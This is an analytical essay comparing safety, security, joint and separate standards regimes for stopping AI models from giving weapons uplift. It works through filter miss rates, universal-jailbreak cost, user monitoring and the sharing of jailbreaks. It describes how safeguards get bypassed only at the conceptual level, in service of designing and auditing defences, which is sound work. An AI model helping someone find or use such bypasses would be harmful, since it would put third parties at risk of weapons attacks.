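Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. Their example is a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that the recipient can tell if noise has changed anything. But somebody who alters the message on purpose can calculate a new checksum. To prevent that, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

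Measuring how often an AI model refuses a fixed list of dangerous requests is like using a checksum, because it can reveal ordinary errors but offers little protection against someone looking for a dangerous request that the model will answer.

Lin and colleagues, however, don't assign weapons uplift to security as clearly as their boundary between safety and security suggests. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's "data, algorithms, or operations". A customer who asks a plain question about weapons attacks none of these. For chatbots, Lin and colleagues list jailbreaks and deliberate misuse under security, but put avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety. A toxin recipe could therefore count under either heading, depending on how the customer got it. One of their diagrams places misuse where the two fields overlap, and they recommend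 unified risk management.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which the research organisation FAR.AI proposes a minimal standard for safeguards, is a firmer example of the security approach. It covers chemical and biological weapons as well as cyberattacks, and compares models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a whole subject. If the testers find none, they report a statistical lower bound on the cost.

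This measurement avoids the problem Ladkin raised about estimating motive, because it records how much effort a bypass takes, not how many people want one. The results also show that protection is uneven. Some developers have hardened their defences, but testers can break others' quickly and with little effort, and a company may protect one subject much better than another.

However, the standard's own reasoning implies a limit to this approach. An attacker stopped by one model can look for another that will help. The public's protection therefore depends on the least protected capable model the attacker can find, but a security assessment normally covers only one supplier's system. The effort needed to jailbreak a model also does not show whether its answer would help someone make a weapon.

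### The case for doing both

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) takes malicious use as its first case study. Developers train models to refuse harmful instructions, which serves safety. Determined users will try to get round the refusals, and defending against these attempts is security work. Neither task is much use against such users without the other.

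Qi and colleagues argue that safety teams can learn a lot from average results, but security teams have to test for the worst case because an attacker can make a rare failure happen every time. A safeguard that fails the worst-case test may still prevent many accidents.

Some critics doubt that jailbreaks matter, because a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb are often naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that the broken safeguard is still a security failure, and that learning to defend it now prepares developers for models whose answers will be more dangerous. The evidence of uplift has grown since they wrote this in 2024, so their advice to prepare looks sound.

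They also have evidence that organisations overlook security unless someone mentions it specifically. American medical device makers already had to manage safety risks, yet in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance telling them to consider cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022. One AI developer's 2023 technical report used the word "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, and none of those five uses concerned attacks on AI.

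The joint approach has some commercial support. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) offers a single classification of AI risks for both safety and security. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes how developers' policies also combine the two. This suggests that companies find joint assessment practical, though it doesn't show that it works better.

Safety and security can still conflict. Qi and colleagues give the example of adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them, but can make the model less accurate for honest users. Someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and asking both teams to contribute does not settle who makes that decision.

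Blame can be just as hard to assign. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American court might hold a company liable if it had no safeguards and its model caused harm. If the company followed best practice and a user got past the safeguards anyway, the user's act might break the legal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled best practice for stopping such attacks. A joint standard could set one, but it would have to make one person responsible for the whole risk. Otherwise the safety team may assume that the safeguards hold, as IEC TR 63069 allows in factories, and the security team may assume that they block the right things.

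### The case for separate rules

Khlaaf and Myers West give the strongest reason to keep weapons uplift out of safety engineering, though they don't propose a separate regime. They accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", meaning the replacement of established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones. They point out that worries about how people might misuse a new technology are old, and arose over nuclear proliferation and cybercrime. Safety engineers know how to assess a hazard of a specific system in a specific setting, and such worries don't concern a hazard of that kind.

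Their main concern is military and other critical systems. If "safe" comes to mean that a model refuses to help with weapons, a buyer may take it to mean that the model is reliable enough to help select targets. A model could easily have one of these properties without the other.

This partly conflicts with Khlaaf's earlier view that a safety assessment can include threats. The two views are compatible if the assessment covers a particular service with known users and uses, such as an assistant for a hospital laboratory, but not if it covers everything that anyone might do with a general-purpose model.

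A second reason for separate rules is that many of the best places to stop an attack are outside the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes this point about specialised biological models, which work with genetic or protein sequences instead of conversation. These models have no representation of a user's intent and cannot refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from controls around them, such as access that depends on who the user is, limits on releasing weights, incident reports, and checks on orders for DNA and laboratory supplies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists DNA screening among its priorities for biological and chemical security.

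A misuse regime built on these ideas would resemble the controls on nuclear material and laboratory pathogens more than a product standard. It would assign duties to model developers, DNA companies and laboratories, and would start from the person seeking a weapon, as NIST's draft guidelines do. An AI company that had met its own duties might still have to act if a DNA company reported a suspicious customer.

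The obvious drawback of a separate regime is that it would start almost from scratch, whereas safety and security committees have decades of experience, agreed vocabularies and trained assessors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that new practices for the most capable models do not fully match established risk management and may even undermine it. It also notes that existing risk management standards mainly address narrow AI systems, so an old standard may not fit well. A separate regime might also lead developers to treat misuse as a matter for customer checks and the police, and to neglect the design of the model.

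### How the four compare

The table rates each approach on six tests. The ratings are judgements of how each approach would perform if a committee applied it in its usual form.

| Test | Safety | Security | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to third parties | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| An opponent who adapts | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong if it borrows security methods |
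| Duties before and after release | Both, but stronger on design | Both, but only for attacks | Both | Both |
| Auditability | A failure rate, with no agreed limit | A test against a stated attacker | Both kinds of evidence, if one person is responsible | Records of checks, with few settled criteria |
| Openly released weights | Can act before release | Very little | Can act before release | Can restrict the release itself |
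| Legitimate research | Can weigh benefits against risks | Little guidance | Can weigh benefits against risks | Can give vetted users more access |

The joint approach is best for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The safety assessment should lead, because it starts with the people who might die and can show the security team which restrictions are worth defending. For published weights and researcher access, the joint approach also needs the kind of rules that a separate regime would contain.

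Published weights are difficult to govern under any standards family, but the safety approach can at least require changes before release. The Singapore Consensus lists two research priorities that would help: filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data, and "tamper resistant unlearning", which aims to remove dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that a downloader cannot easily train it back in. In Guide 51's terms, these are the closest equivalents to inherently safe design, since they don't rely on a guard that the user can remove. Both are still research goals, so a standard could not yet rely on them. Until it can, the remaining choice is whether to release the weights at all, and a product standard is an odd place to decide that.

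The research test matters because the simplest way to reduce misuse is to refuse whole subjects, which would also stop people from developing vaccines. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing by topic is inadequate in cybersecurity, where the same help can serve attackers and defenders, and proposes judging each request on several dimensions. Biology has the same problem, but judging requests more carefully may not be enough if a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner type the same words. Checking who they are gives the model's developer more information for telling them apart.

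*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine intentional misuse, including weapons development, along with other risks they can link directly to a company's action or inaction. This sets the audit's scope, but auditors also need a requirement to check, and each approach supplies a different one.

### One filter, three requirements

Suppose a developer runs a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests before they reach its model. A standards committee could write the requirement for this filter in at least three ways. The figures in the table are invented.

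| Version | Requirement | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety function | The filter misses no more than 2% of dangerous requests | The results of a large set of test requests |
| Security countermeasure | The filter withstands a biology graduate with no special knowledge of AI, two months to spend and a budget of $20,000 | Whether testers with the same resources can find a universal jailbreak |
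| Misuse control | The developer verifies users who want sensitive answers, monitors use across sessions, and acts on each alert within a day | User records, alerts and response times |

Meta has published a figure that resembles the safety version. When it released its Muse Spark model, it claimed a 98% refusal rate for bioweapons requests, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). If the 2% miss rate were treated as a probability of failure on demand, it would fall within SIL 1, the lowest level in IEC 61508.

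That comparison is too generous, because the per-demand scale is for functions that act no more than once a year. Suppose 100 people seeking weapons each send 50 dangerous requests in a year. The filter faces 5,000 requests and misses about 100. If the misses are independent, each person has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>). A hundred misses a year is about 0.011 an hour, more than 1,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1 on the scale for frequent use. To meet that limit, the filter could miss only about one request in 57,000.

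One missed request seldom gives somebody a weapon, but an auditor who looked only at the 98% could badly misjudge how often the filter fails. To be 95% confident of the stricter figure through testing, the auditor would need about 171,000 dangerous test requests without a miss, and the requests would have to resemble those of real attackers. IEC 61508 normally supports such targets with strict development methods, but Khlaaf points out that many of these don't transfer to machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

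A model could score perfectly on the test set and still be vulnerable to a jailbreak. Once somebody finds wording that works every time, failures are no longer independent, and the measured failure rate is no longer a good estimate of how often the model will fail. The safety version of the standard gives the auditor no reason to look for that wording.

Under the security version of the requirement, the auditor would look for a jailbreak. If the testers spent two months and $20,000 without finding one, the filter would pass. But the requirement assumes that each attacker would have to pay the full cost. If someone spends $25,000 on finding a jailbreak and shares it with 100 people, the cost is $250 per person, and someone with no skill can use the jailbreak.

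This auditor could also miss dangerous questions that the filter doesn't cover. Suppose the developer forgot to include a particular toxin in the filter's list of dangerous subjects. A customer could ask about it directly and get a full answer without a jailbreak. The testers may never notice, because their job is to get past the filter's restrictions and none applies to this toxin. An auditor of the safety version might catch the omission, but only if someone other than the people who wrote the list supplied the test requests.

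The misuse version deals better with users who ask plain questions, because monitoring can connect requests that look harmless individually. It also gives a vaccine researcher a way to get an answer that the filter would otherwise block. However, the auditor sees mainly the cases that the system caught. Suppose the records show 40 genuine cases of misuse in a year, each dealt with within a day. If monitoring catches only one case in ten, another 360 went unnoticed. Weaker monitoring would make the records look better, because they would show fewer cases. The auditor could also approve the user checks without learning that a vetted scientist meant harm. The FBI concluded that such a scientist sent the American anthrax letters.

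An auditor who applied all three versions would catch much more. Test requests would reveal ordinary failures, paid attackers would look for jailbreaks, and planted accounts could show how much misuse goes undetected. The auditor would still need a biologist to say which answers help someone make a weapon, since a filter can pass every test while blocking the wrong information.

If the developer later publishes the model's weights, none of these results will still apply, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter, the user checks or the monitoring.
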